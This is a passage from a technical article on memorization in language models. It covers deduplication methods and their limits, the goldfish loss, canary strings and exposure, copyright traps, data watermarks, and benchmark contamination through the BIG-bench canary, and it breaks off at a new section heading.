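A single memorization rate for a model combines boilerplate with everything else, and a small amount of boilerplate can dominate it. Comma reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 2.15 percent of its outputs after training prefixes. Of the 1,000 passages in that test, 26 occurred at least ten times in the corpus, and Comma continued these correctly in 48.5 percent of attempts. For the other 974, the rate was about 0.9 percent. The average is therefore

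0.026 × 48.5% + 0.974 × 0.9% ≈ 2.1%

and more than half of it comes from 26 passages. The figure of 2.15 percent is far too low for heavily repeated text and more than twice the rate for the rest.

Code has a similar effect on the results without a prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports that removing outputs that looked like code lowered OLMo 3's rate of long matches without a prompt from 41.4 to 8.7 percent. The rate after training prefixes fell only from 9.0 to 6.3 percent, so most of the apparent difference between the two rates was due to code.

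These averages are of little use for judging whether a model has memorized private or rare text. A letter that occurs once in the training data contributes almost nothing to either figure, whether or not the model can reproduce it. A developer who stopped a model from producing licenses could greatly reduce its average without making it any less likely to reproduce the letter. Separate rates for passages with one copy, a few copies and many copies would be more informative, if the counts include near-duplicates.

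Average overlap can also fall while some long copies remain. When Aerni and colleagues instructed the chat models to write only original text, the average overlap for the Llama models fell from about 16 to 6 percent, but the models they tested still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters.

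## How duplicates are removed and what removal changes

Because repetition causes so much of this copying, developers remove duplicates from their data before training. They usually apply several methods in turn, starting with the one that needs the least compute, since each finds copies that the others miss.

### Identical documents

The method that needs the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, and different texts almost never do if the number has enough digits. The software hashes every document, groups those with the same number, and keeps one from each group.

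*Olmo 3* describes two rounds of duplicate removal. The first handled each of 104 web crawls separately and removed 24 percent of the documents. The second compared the crawls with one another and removed a further 43 percent of the original number.

Hashing misses any copy that differs by even one character. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a collection of news sentences, in which two copies of a sentence are identical except that one opens with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)".

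### Long shared passages

A suffix array finds text that two documents share word for word, even if everything around it differs. The word "banana" shows how it works. In alphabetical order, the strings that start at each of its letters and run to the end are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

When the endings of the word "banana" are sorted alphabetically, "ana" and "anana" are neighbours. Both begin with "ana", so "ana" must occur twice in the word. To find duplicates in a dataset, the software joins all the documents into one long text, sorts every position by the text that follows it, and compares neighbours in the sorted list. Lee and colleagues counted any match of at least 50 tokens as a duplicate and deleted it from one of the two documents.

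This method can find a license inside thousands of different programs, or a long quotation on many web pages. It misses passages where a word changes at least once every 50 tokens, such as a template with a new name in each sentence. It can also remove useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that a credit to an author often recurs across documents, so the software might delete the credit and leave the text it belongs to.

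The OLMo 3 developers used a higher threshold of 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, and kept at least one occurrence of each passage. They also deleted short strings between two repeated passages, which helps with templates that contain a field that varies. This step removed 14 percent of the remaining text.

### Near-duplicate documents

MinHash finds whole documents that are similar but not identical. It first breaks each document into overlapping sequences, often of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. If two pages share 90 sequences and each has 10 of its own, s is 90/110, or about 0.82.

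Calculating s for every pair would take far too long, since 10 billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. MinHash avoids this by hashing every sequence in a document and keeping only the smallest value. Each distinct sequence across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same smallest value if they share the sequence with the smallest hash, which happens with probability s.

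One such comparison says little, so the software repeats the process with many hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r. It flags two documents if all r values match in at least one group. The probability follows in steps:

- All r values in a particular group match with probability sʳ.
- That group fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ.
- All b groups fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

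The chance that the software flags the pair is therefore

P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 groups of 8 to build FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Similarity s | 14 groups of 8 | 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
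| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The larger setting separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones more sharply, but it needs 9,000 hash functions instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues judged that the smaller setting's savings in computing and storage were worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

The software then joins flagged pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each. If A matches C and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B do not match each other. To avoid deleting documents that are not duplicates, Lee and colleagues also required that two documents be at least 80 percent similar by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check that its developers skipped for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters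 to save time, accepting some wrong deletions.

MinHash is sensitive to scattered edits because changing one word alters all five of the five-word sequences that contain it. If someone replaces one word in ten at random, about 59 percent of the sequences survive (0.9⁵). The similarity s is then about 0.59/1.41, or 0.42, and FineWeb's settings flag the pair only about 1 percent of the time. Yet in experiments by Shilov and colleagues, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added about 60 percent as much to memorization as an exact copy.

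MinHash also misses repeated fragments. Two 1,000-word programs that share a 150-word license and nothing else have a similarity of about 0.08, so the software will almost never flag them. Lowering the threshold would catch more shared fragments, but it would also delete whole documents that contain plenty of original text.

### Similar meaning or appearance

Another way to compare documents uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts or pictures so that similar items get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

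cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares two texts represented as lists of numbers, and equals 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) first removed exact copies from a small language model's training data by hashing, then removed texts whose cosine similarity to another text was above 0.92. Together, the two steps removed 11.6 percent of the tokens, mostly where several datasets had drawn on the same web crawls.

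Embeddings can match two reports of the same event that share few phrases. They are poor at finding a copied paragraph in a long page, because the rest of the page also affects the embedding. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that removing texts with the same meaning matters more as models improve, because a capable model learns much the same thing from each of them. This is mainly a reason to expect that removing them will make training more efficient. Shilov and colleagues found that wording matters much more than meaning for verbatim recall.

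A file hash can't match a picture to a cropped or resized copy, but embeddings, such as those from CLIP, still can. Comparing whole pictures misses parts that repeat across different pictures, such as the carpet seller's showroom or a watermark, so developers use separate watermark filters.

### How much less the models copied

Lee and colleagues tested MinHash and the suffix array on four standard datasets. The builders of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates by hashing paragraphs or the first 100 characters of each article.

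| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate items found by MinHash | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The suffix array found little duplication in the One Billion Word Benchmark because 90 percent of its items are shorter than 50 tokens. In C4, most clusters of near-duplicates were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 members. Many of the near-duplicates were computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates.

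One 61-word sentence recommending design ideas for a wedding appeared 61,036 times in C4's training data and 61 times in its validation set. Developers set aside a validation set to measure how well a model predicts new text, so this overlap makes a model that memorizes look better at that than it is. About 4.6 percent of C4's validation items had a near-duplicate in the training data.

The researchers then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a verbatim copy of at least 50 tokens:

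| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, deduplication had reduced copying at least tenfold. After two, the reduction was about sixfold for MinHash and ninefold for the suffix array. The gap should narrow because a second epoch shows the model every text again, but these are single training runs and the changes are small. Kandpal and colleagues later took larger samples from the first and third models and found a twentyfold difference.

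The two deduplicated models predicted new text about as well as the original, and sometimes better. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the original model closely reproduced the continuation more than 40 percent of the time. The deduplicated models did so less often, but they still copied documents that had been duplicated in the original C4 more often than unique ones.

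Carlini and colleagues tested the same three models with the prefix test and also found less memorization after deduplication. They suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies, partly because "duplicate" can reasonably be defined in several ways.

### Copies that survive

Many copies survive because the software never compares them. Developers often split a large dataset into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, because a suffix array takes up about 8 bytes of memory per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens. The OLMo 3 developers used 32 shards for MinHash. If they assigned documents at random, two near-duplicates had a 3 percent chance of landing in the same shard, and up to 32 copies of a widely copied page could survive, one in each shard.

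Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, calculated the effect for a suffix-array search that deletes every copy with a match in its own shard. If C copies of a passage are spread at random over N shards, the expected share that survives is

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 50 shards, 98 percent of passages that occur twice survive. Of a passage with 100 copies, about 14 remain.

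Repeated fragments also survive when developers compare only whole documents. Wang and colleagues at Tencent ran MinHash over all of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, then split the remaining documents into lines and counted how often each line occurred. They treated all numbers as the same, so that lines from a template would match even if their dates or prices differed. Lines that occurred only once made up 54 percent of the text. Another 22 percent consisted of lines with two to four copies, and 11 percent of lines with more than 20. The most frequent lines were mostly page templates, menus, advertisements, and copyright and license notices. The less frequent ones were more varied and included quotations and passages shared by different versions of a text.

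A repeated quotation can survive every deduplication step. If a 60-word passage from a novel appears on a hundred otherwise different pages, MinHash finds little overlap between the pages. A suffix array with a threshold of 50 tokens would find the passage, but OLMo 3's threshold of 500 bytes would usually be too high. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that reworded templates and near-duplicates with scattered changes also remain in several large public datasets.

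Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of each text in the dataset. A model that goes through the data several times, as Comma did, still trains on that copy repeatedly and may memorize it. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that deduplication does not protect material such as passwords and medical records, which developers should keep out of training data.

### When removing more makes a model worse

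Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of the web, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They expected that removing more duplicates would give better models, so they first applied MinHash to the whole collection, starting with the newest snapshot and comparing each older one with all those already processed. This removed up to 90 percent of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall.

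To measure quality, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version of the data and compared scores on standard tests. Global deduplication hardly improved scores over no deduplication. When they instead deduplicated each snapshot by itself, 20 trillion tokens remained, and the models did clearly better, matching those trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier high-quality dataset.

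An experiment on one snapshot from 2013 suggested why. The researchers trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that global deduplication had kept, and another on text that it had removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A good page may stay online for years and appear in 50 snapshots, while a junk page may appear in only one. Global deduplication keeps one copy of each, so the good page goes from having 50 times the junk page's weight in the training data to having the same weight.

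Penedo and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing smaller clusters can do harm. They also tried milder ways to remove copies across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, but all of them made the models worse.

These tests measured quality rather than memorization, and they probably understate the effect of the copies left in the data. If a page occurs 100 times in 20 trillion tokens, a random sample of 350 billion tokens contains only 1.75 copies on average, while a model trained on the full dataset would be trained on all 100. The researchers ran a similar simulation and concluded that small training runs are a poor test of deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves many copies. When Wang and colleagues ran MinHash across all the snapshots in FineWeb-Edu,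 it removed 84 percent of the tokens.

Wang and colleagues also compared different methods on this dataset, training each model on 295 billion tokens. The last column is the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Method | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
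| MinHash, then suffix array in shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 905 billion | 52.90 |

Removing whole duplicate documents gave no benefit unless repeated passages were removed too. In an earlier test, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) similarly found that MinHash, which detects near-duplicate documents, did not perform as well alone as the suffix array, which finds exact repeated passages. Keeping exactly one copy of each passage removed the most text but gave the smallest gain of the three passage-level methods.

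The method in the last row keeps more copies of short and moderately common passages. With the settings used, it keeps seven copies of a 256-character passage that occurs 33 times, but only one copy if the passage occurs 200 times. It also keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. The method's lead over the suffix array is only 0.11 points, too small to show that it is better.

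### Removing copies and putting some back

Since then, several developers have combined global deduplication with deliberate repetition. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates and records the cluster's size. It then uses these sizes to decide how often to repeat each document, a step called rehydration. This step improved results even for languages that had gained little or nothing from deduplication. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate.

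The developers of K2-V2, an open language model, removed near-duplicates across 99 web snapshots and other sources. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the main benefit of removing duplicates is control over which texts to repeat. The largest clusters of duplicates were usually standard legal text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. OLMo 3's developers also removed duplicates first, but they chose what to repeat by quality scores instead of the original number of copies. Some developers still deduplicate each snapshot separately, as FineWeb originally did, including those of the Portuguese model in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026).

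This approach should greatly reduce the copying of boilerplate, because a license no longer appears hundreds of thousands of times. It offers less protection for popular or well-written pages, because those are the pages developers repeat.

### Skipping some tokens in training

Developers can also change training so that models memorize less of the repeated text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed the goldfish loss, which excludes a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, from the loss calculation. The model still receives those tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, it has to predict each excluded token from its general knowledge of language.

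Long copies become unlikely because the model has to get every token right. In the researchers' example, a model gives each token of a memorized passage a probability of 0.999, so it reproduces 256 tokens in 77 percent of attempts. If training skips every third token and the model guesses each of those correctly with a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1 percent.

The software has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model will eventually learn the whole passage. It therefore decides whether to skip each token by hashing the 13 tokens before it. This works when a passage recurs word for word on different pages, but a changed word can change which of the next 13 tokens are skipped. The model can then learn some of the tokens skipped in the original from a near-duplicate.

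In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, they trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens that included 50 copies each of 2,000 Wikipedia passages. When training skipped a third or a quarter of the tokens, the models reproduced little more of these passages than a model that had never trained on them.

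Scores on standard tests did not consistently fall, but the models learned more slowly. A model trained with a quarter of the tokens skipped needed 26.7 billion tokens to predict new text as well as an ordinary model trained on 20 billion. The method also prevents recitation better than it hides which passages were used in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, one form of membership inference still identified more than 60 percent of the training passages.

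Later work suggests that the goldfish loss also works in larger models and may have smaller drawbacks than this. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that it reduced exact recitation in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they had not been trained on. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), skipping only 2 percent of tokens prevented long copies without lowering test scores. Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, was trained with the goldfish loss throughout a full-scale run. Its developers inserted book passages into the training data at different frequencies. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the finished models reproduced these passages no better than unrelated books, however often the passages had appeared.

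### Changing a finished model

Deduplication and the goldfish loss cannot help once a model is trained. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) added a small network just before the last layer of a finished model and left the original weights unchanged. While the added network is trained, random noise limits how much detail can pass through it. This is meant to let general information through and remove the fine detail needed to recite text exactly.

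The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on overlapping 100-token passages from well-known books. They prompted the model with the first part of each passage and counted the passages it would complete word for word at least once in a thousand attempts. For *Animal Farm*, adding a layer with noise reduced the count from 1,506 to 106. An ordinary added layer without the noise reduced it to 502, so the additional training alone made about two-thirds of the passages harder to extract. The noisy layer had a much weaker effect on *Crime and Punishment*, where the count fell from 1,432 to 957.

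Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, though the ordinary layer lowered it almost as much. The score of Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba, fell only from 49.7 to 49.5. Both models generated text 9 to 10 percent more slowly. Since the original weights do not change, they still contain the memorized passages, and anyone who has the weights can remove the added layer.

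## Planted strings that test what a model has learned

Researchers who measure memorization have to allow for text that a model could have predicted without memorizing it. Anyone who can add to the training data can avoid this problem by planting a random string and later testing whether the model has learned it. Researchers call such a string a canary, after the birds that once warned coal miners of gas.

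### Why the string has to be random

The probability a language model gives a phrase depends on how natural the phrase is as well as on whether the model trained on it. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), any decent model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. To separate these effects, a tester needs to compare a phrase with equally natural ones that were not in the data, which are hard to find for ordinary prose.

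Comparison strings are easy to find when the planted string is random. Suppose a tester draws a nine-digit number at random and plants the sentence "The random number is" followed by that number in the training data. Any of the other 999,999,999 numbers could have been drawn instead, so they form an exact comparison group. The model may well assign a higher probability to some numbers, such as 123456789, than to others, but the draw didn't depend on those probabilities. If the planted number gets an unusually high probability, the cause is either training or luck, and the tester can calculate how likely such a result would be by luck alone.

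### Exposure

After training, the tester calculates the model's loss on the sentence with each possible number in it and ranks the numbers, with the lowest loss first. *The Secret Sharer* turns the planted number's rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank)

Exposure is measured in bits. With 10⁹ possibilities, the first term is about 29.9.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance of this rank or better if the model never saw the number |
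|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the random draw. If the model never saw the planted number, that number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N, where N is the number of possibilities. Exactly r of those ranks are r or better, so

P(rank r or better) = r / N = 2^(−exposure)

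Each extra bit halves the probability of getting the result by chance, so the tester can choose a false-positive rate in advance. That rate applies to one string tested once. Someone who plants 1,000 strings and reports only the best result has had 1,000 chances of a false positive.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, points out that exposure averages about 1 without memorization, because the string then tends to rank near the middle. An exposure of 0 means that the string ranked last, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, equates it with no memorization. Values are comparable only between sets of the same size. For example, the exposure of a planted three-digit number cannot exceed 10 bits, however well the model has memorized it.

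Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network with about 600,000 weights on it. The network ranked the planted number as the most likely of a billion possibilities. The second most likely, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely. But greedy decoding would not have produced the planted number, because 0 was the most likely first digit. In a similar experiment with a social security number, the network needed the first two to four digits before it completed the rest. Exposure can therefore reveal memorization that a simple generation test would miss.

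Ranking a billion sentences is practical only for a small model. For larger models, the planted string can be ranked against a random sample, but a sample of a million cannot show an exposure much above 20 bits. The researchers therefore also fitted a skewed bell curve to the sample's losses to estimate how many of the remaining strings would rank above the planted one. The curve matched a million sampled losses well, but the estimate for a top-ranked string still depends on the far end of the curve, where there are few or no samples to check it against.

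### What developers learn from canaries

Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The canaries were short sequences of random words. When a canary appeared once among a billion training sequences, the researchers found no sign of memorization. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, which ranks it in the top thousandth of the candidates but far from first. A translation model trained on just 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that was inserted four times.

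Canaries also let a developer compare training methods, because they reveal differences in memorization that accuracy does not show. Carlini and colleagues trained two language models to almost the same accuracy with different settings. They could extract a canary from one model after nine insertions, while the other memorized much less. In another experiment, exposure peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best, so stopping training early did not prevent memorization.

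*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) adds secret codes to fine-tuning examples. The researchers check whether the model outputs a code. They also rank the true code against alternatives, which can detect slight memorization even when no output contains the code. To see whether the codes affect performance, they train another model without them.

### Traps for authors and publishers

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps, and dictionary publishers added made-up words, so that they could recognize copies. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea for authors who want to know whether a model trained on their books. They used Llama 2 7B to generate traps, passages of mostly odd text, and inserted them at random points in public-domain books, with a different trap for each book. The books then went into the training data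 of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

The researchers compared 500 planted traps of each kind with 500 that they had generated in the same way but left out. For each trap, they divided CroissantLLM's loss by that of Llama 2 7B, to allow for how predictable the text was. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
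|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A hundred copies of a 50-token trap were practically undetectable, even though the model trained on each trap 200 times over two passes through the data. Repeating a real sentence from the book instead made no difference. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the collection.

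Even an AUC of 0.748 would not prove much about a single book. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average score of planted traps is only about one standard deviation from that of unused traps. A publisher with 20 independent traps could average their scores, which would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5. The difference would then be about four standard deviations, which is strong evidence, but this would take 2 million tokens of trap text.

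Readers wouldn't put up with that much odd text in a novel, so traps are more practical for websites, where the text can be hidden. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. A news publisher could hide copies this way across thousands of articles.

The least predictable traps were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65 for the most predictable. The loss on unpredictable text starts out high, so training can lower it a lot, and a detection test picks up the drop. Reciting such text is harder because ordinary prediction helps less. This is consistent with the experiments on Pythia, which tested recitation and found that models usually reproduced less of a passage after its words had been shuffled.

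### Calculating the odds of a false accusation

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) test whether a model was trained on a set of documents by making a random change to the documents before publication. They call this change a "data watermark", which is unrelated to the marks on stock photos. In the simplest version, a publisher draws one string of random characters and adds it to the end of every document before putting them online. To test a model later, the publisher compares its loss on that string with its loss on many other random strings. If only one in 10,000 has a loss as low, then a model that had not trained on the documents would have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing this result, because the publisher's string was also drawn at random. Exposure relies on the same reasoning.

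Strength is expressed as a z-score:

z = (loss on the planted string − average loss on unused strings) / standard deviation of the losses on unused strings

A z-score far below zero suggests memorization. Marking more documents lowers the loss on the planted string, but in the researchers' small test models the benefit levelled off at about 200 documents. A longer string also helps, because the loss is averaged over the string's tokens and its random variation shrinks roughly with the square root of the string's length. If the drop in loss stays the same, a string four times as long puts the z-score about twice as far below zero.

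Wei and colleagues studied BLOOM, a large model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. That data includes StackExchange forum posts, some of which quote file hashes, long codes that look like random characters. The researchers tested frequently quoted hashes as if someone had planted them. Hashes that occurred at least 90 times nearly always had a z-score below −2, and some of the longest, with 128 characters, were more than 10 standard deviations from the average after as few as 12 occurrences. Two frequent hashes gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document, so a publisher would do better to spread the copies across documents.

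The difference between 90 copies and Meeus and colleagues' 1,000 is not surprising. BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about an eighth as much text, and both differences make memorization more likely. The standard of proof also differs. About one unseen string in 40 would have a z-score below −2 by chance. A result at that level is too weak to support a serious accusation, especially from someone who tests many models.

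The calculation is valid only if the publisher drew the string at random and fixed it before the test. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could try thousands of strings on the finished model and present the one with the strongest result. The publisher could rule this out by depositing a record of the string with a third party before publication. As with a stock-photo watermark, even a conclusive result does not show where the developer got the text.

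### How planted text gets lost

Deduplication can delete traps, because they work by repetition. A search for repeated passages of 50 tokens, as in the experiments on C4, would remove nearly all copies of a 100-token trap, and a single copy has little effect, as the table above shows. MinHash compares whole documents and would leave the traps in place. OLMo 3's search might also miss them, since its threshold is 500 bytes and 100 tokens come to roughly 400 characters. Publishers can also vary the copies to avoid detection. Shilov and colleagues got traps past a 50-token search by changing four evenly spaced tokens in each copy, with little loss of memorization.

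Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, which leaves no separate string to delete. The text looks the same to readers, but the model receives different tokens. When each word had its own random replacements, the watermark was about as easy to detect as a random string of 20 characters. It became harder to detect when several publishers used the method, because most of the possible spellings then occurred somewhere in the training data. Software that converts lookalike characters back to normal letters would remove the watermark.

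*LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with synonyms that are even less predictable. It reports better detection than earlier methods across a range of models, with almost no change in meaning. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts in ordinary prose, which are harder to filter out because they resemble the rest of the data. For example, a publisher might describe a plant that doesn't exist and where it grows, then ask a chatbot about the plant to see whether it had learned the description.

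This avoids the need for the probabilities of individual tokens, which the other methods require and many companies do not provide for their chatbots. But invented facts put false information online, and a model that learns them may repeat them to people who do not know they are a test.

### Random keys in pictures

The tests in which SDXL restored damaged pictures lacked a comparison group of pictures it had not trained on. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, solve this with a random key, which is the shade of a plain grey border they put around each training picture. After training, they give the model the caption and the picture without its border, and have it fill in the border. Nothing in the picture indicates the right shade, so a correct answer comes from either memorization or luck. Software can crop the borders from generated pictures, so users never have to see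 them.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 pictures from LAION and counted the borders whose shade was close to the correct one. They found 1,085 within a tolerance of 0.1, 557 within 0.05 and 68 within 0.005. Most of these matches could be luck. If the shades run evenly from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the test covered all 5,000 pictures, a model that always produced medium grey would match about 1,000, 500 and 50 at those tolerances.

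The effect of duplication is much clearer. In another experiment, some pictures appeared several times, each time with a different shade. At the strictest tolerance, the model reproduced at least one of the shades for 10 percent of pictures with two copies and 36 percent of pictures with five. On the same assumptions, chance alone would produce matches for about 2 and 5 percent. Kriplani and colleagues warn that the method may miss memorization when a picture has very many copies, presumably because the conflicting shades blur together.

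Kriplani and colleagues also retested several prompt changes that Somepalli and colleagues had proposed to reduce copying. In the original tests, these changes had lowered the similarity between outputs and training pictures by 4 to 16 percent. In the border test, they made almost no difference. Kriplani and colleagues suggest that the picture itself is such a strong cue that changes to the prompt hardly matter. But if most of the correct borders were lucky guesses, no method could have reduced their number by much, so the retest is weak evidence that the methods fail.

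### The BIG-bench canary

A canary can also label text that developers should leave out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models, was published in 2022 with a unique string of hexadecimal digits in its files. Developers can use the string to find pages with BIG-bench material and drop them before training. Otherwise, a model could train on the answers and get a high score without the skills that the tests are supposed to measure. Other benchmarks later included the same string in their own canaries so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch them too.

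Several models can recite the string. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) that Google's Gemini 3 Pro does so reliably. Her follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 to the list. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 date from November 2025, and there seem to be no published tests of their successors.

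Dave Orr of Google told Blair that the company searches for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not a page has a canary, and does not filter by the string. The search should also catch forum discussions of a question and transcripts of a model working on it. Orr considers this method stronger than filtering by canary, though he would do both. Blair thinks it is weaker because it misses any benchmark that Google did not think to search for. In *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also favours using both methods.

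A developer can search for benchmark questions to find copies that have lost their canary, and for the canary itself to find benchmarks that are not on the developer's list. The developer would lose little data by dropping every page with the canary, since such pages make up a tiny part of the web.

Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic did filter by the string. In its report on the model, Anthropic says it dropped documents that contained the BIG-bench canary, and in some cases whole collections of related documents. It also acknowledges that formatting differences let some test material past the filters. A line break within the string might defeat an exact search, but Anthropic has not said how the string got through.

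### What reciting the canary proves

A model cannot guess a string of 32 hexadecimal digits, which has more than 10³⁶ possible values. If it recites the string without a web search and without the string in its prompt, its training data must have contained it. However, the string appears in many places, including blog posts about AI testing and the files of other benchmarks. Because it is repeated so often, like the text of a software license, a model can memorize it without learning the answer to any BIG-bench question. Reciting it is evidence of incomplete filtering and a reason to check the model's benchmark scores more closely.

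A model can also learn test answers from pages that never had a canary. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 made mistakes on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and reached the fraction 27903/32768. The last step was to add the two numbers, which would have given 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic found that reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by other models had remained in the training data. It asks people who write future tests to attach canaries to their questions, and people who use those tests to attach canaries to the answers that models produce.

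*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, explains how to check whether a model has reproduced its canary. The software looks first for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near matches, in case the model changed or dropped a character. The threshold for a near match must be strict because 22 of the canary's 28 characters are the test's name, the word "canary" and hyphens. A model that made up the other six would already match 79 percent of the canary.

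*AgentFairBench* puts the same canary in its public files and on every unpublished question. It argues that if a model recites the canary and the model's developer never had access to the public files, the unpublished questions must have leaked. But it is hard to show that a developer never collected a public web page or a copy of one. A separate canary for the unpublished questions would make a leak much easier to prove.

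A developer that never sees the test questions doesn't need a filter to keep them out of its training data. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of this kind in August with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners. The test runs a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside a cryptographically protected system, so Google cannot see the questions or use them to improve later models.

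## Extraction tests and when a match counts as evidence

Only someone who can add text to the training data can use a canary. Everyone else has to test a model on text that already exists, such as a news article or a novel, and decide how exact and how probable a copy must be to count as evidence of memorization.

### From free generation to the prefix test

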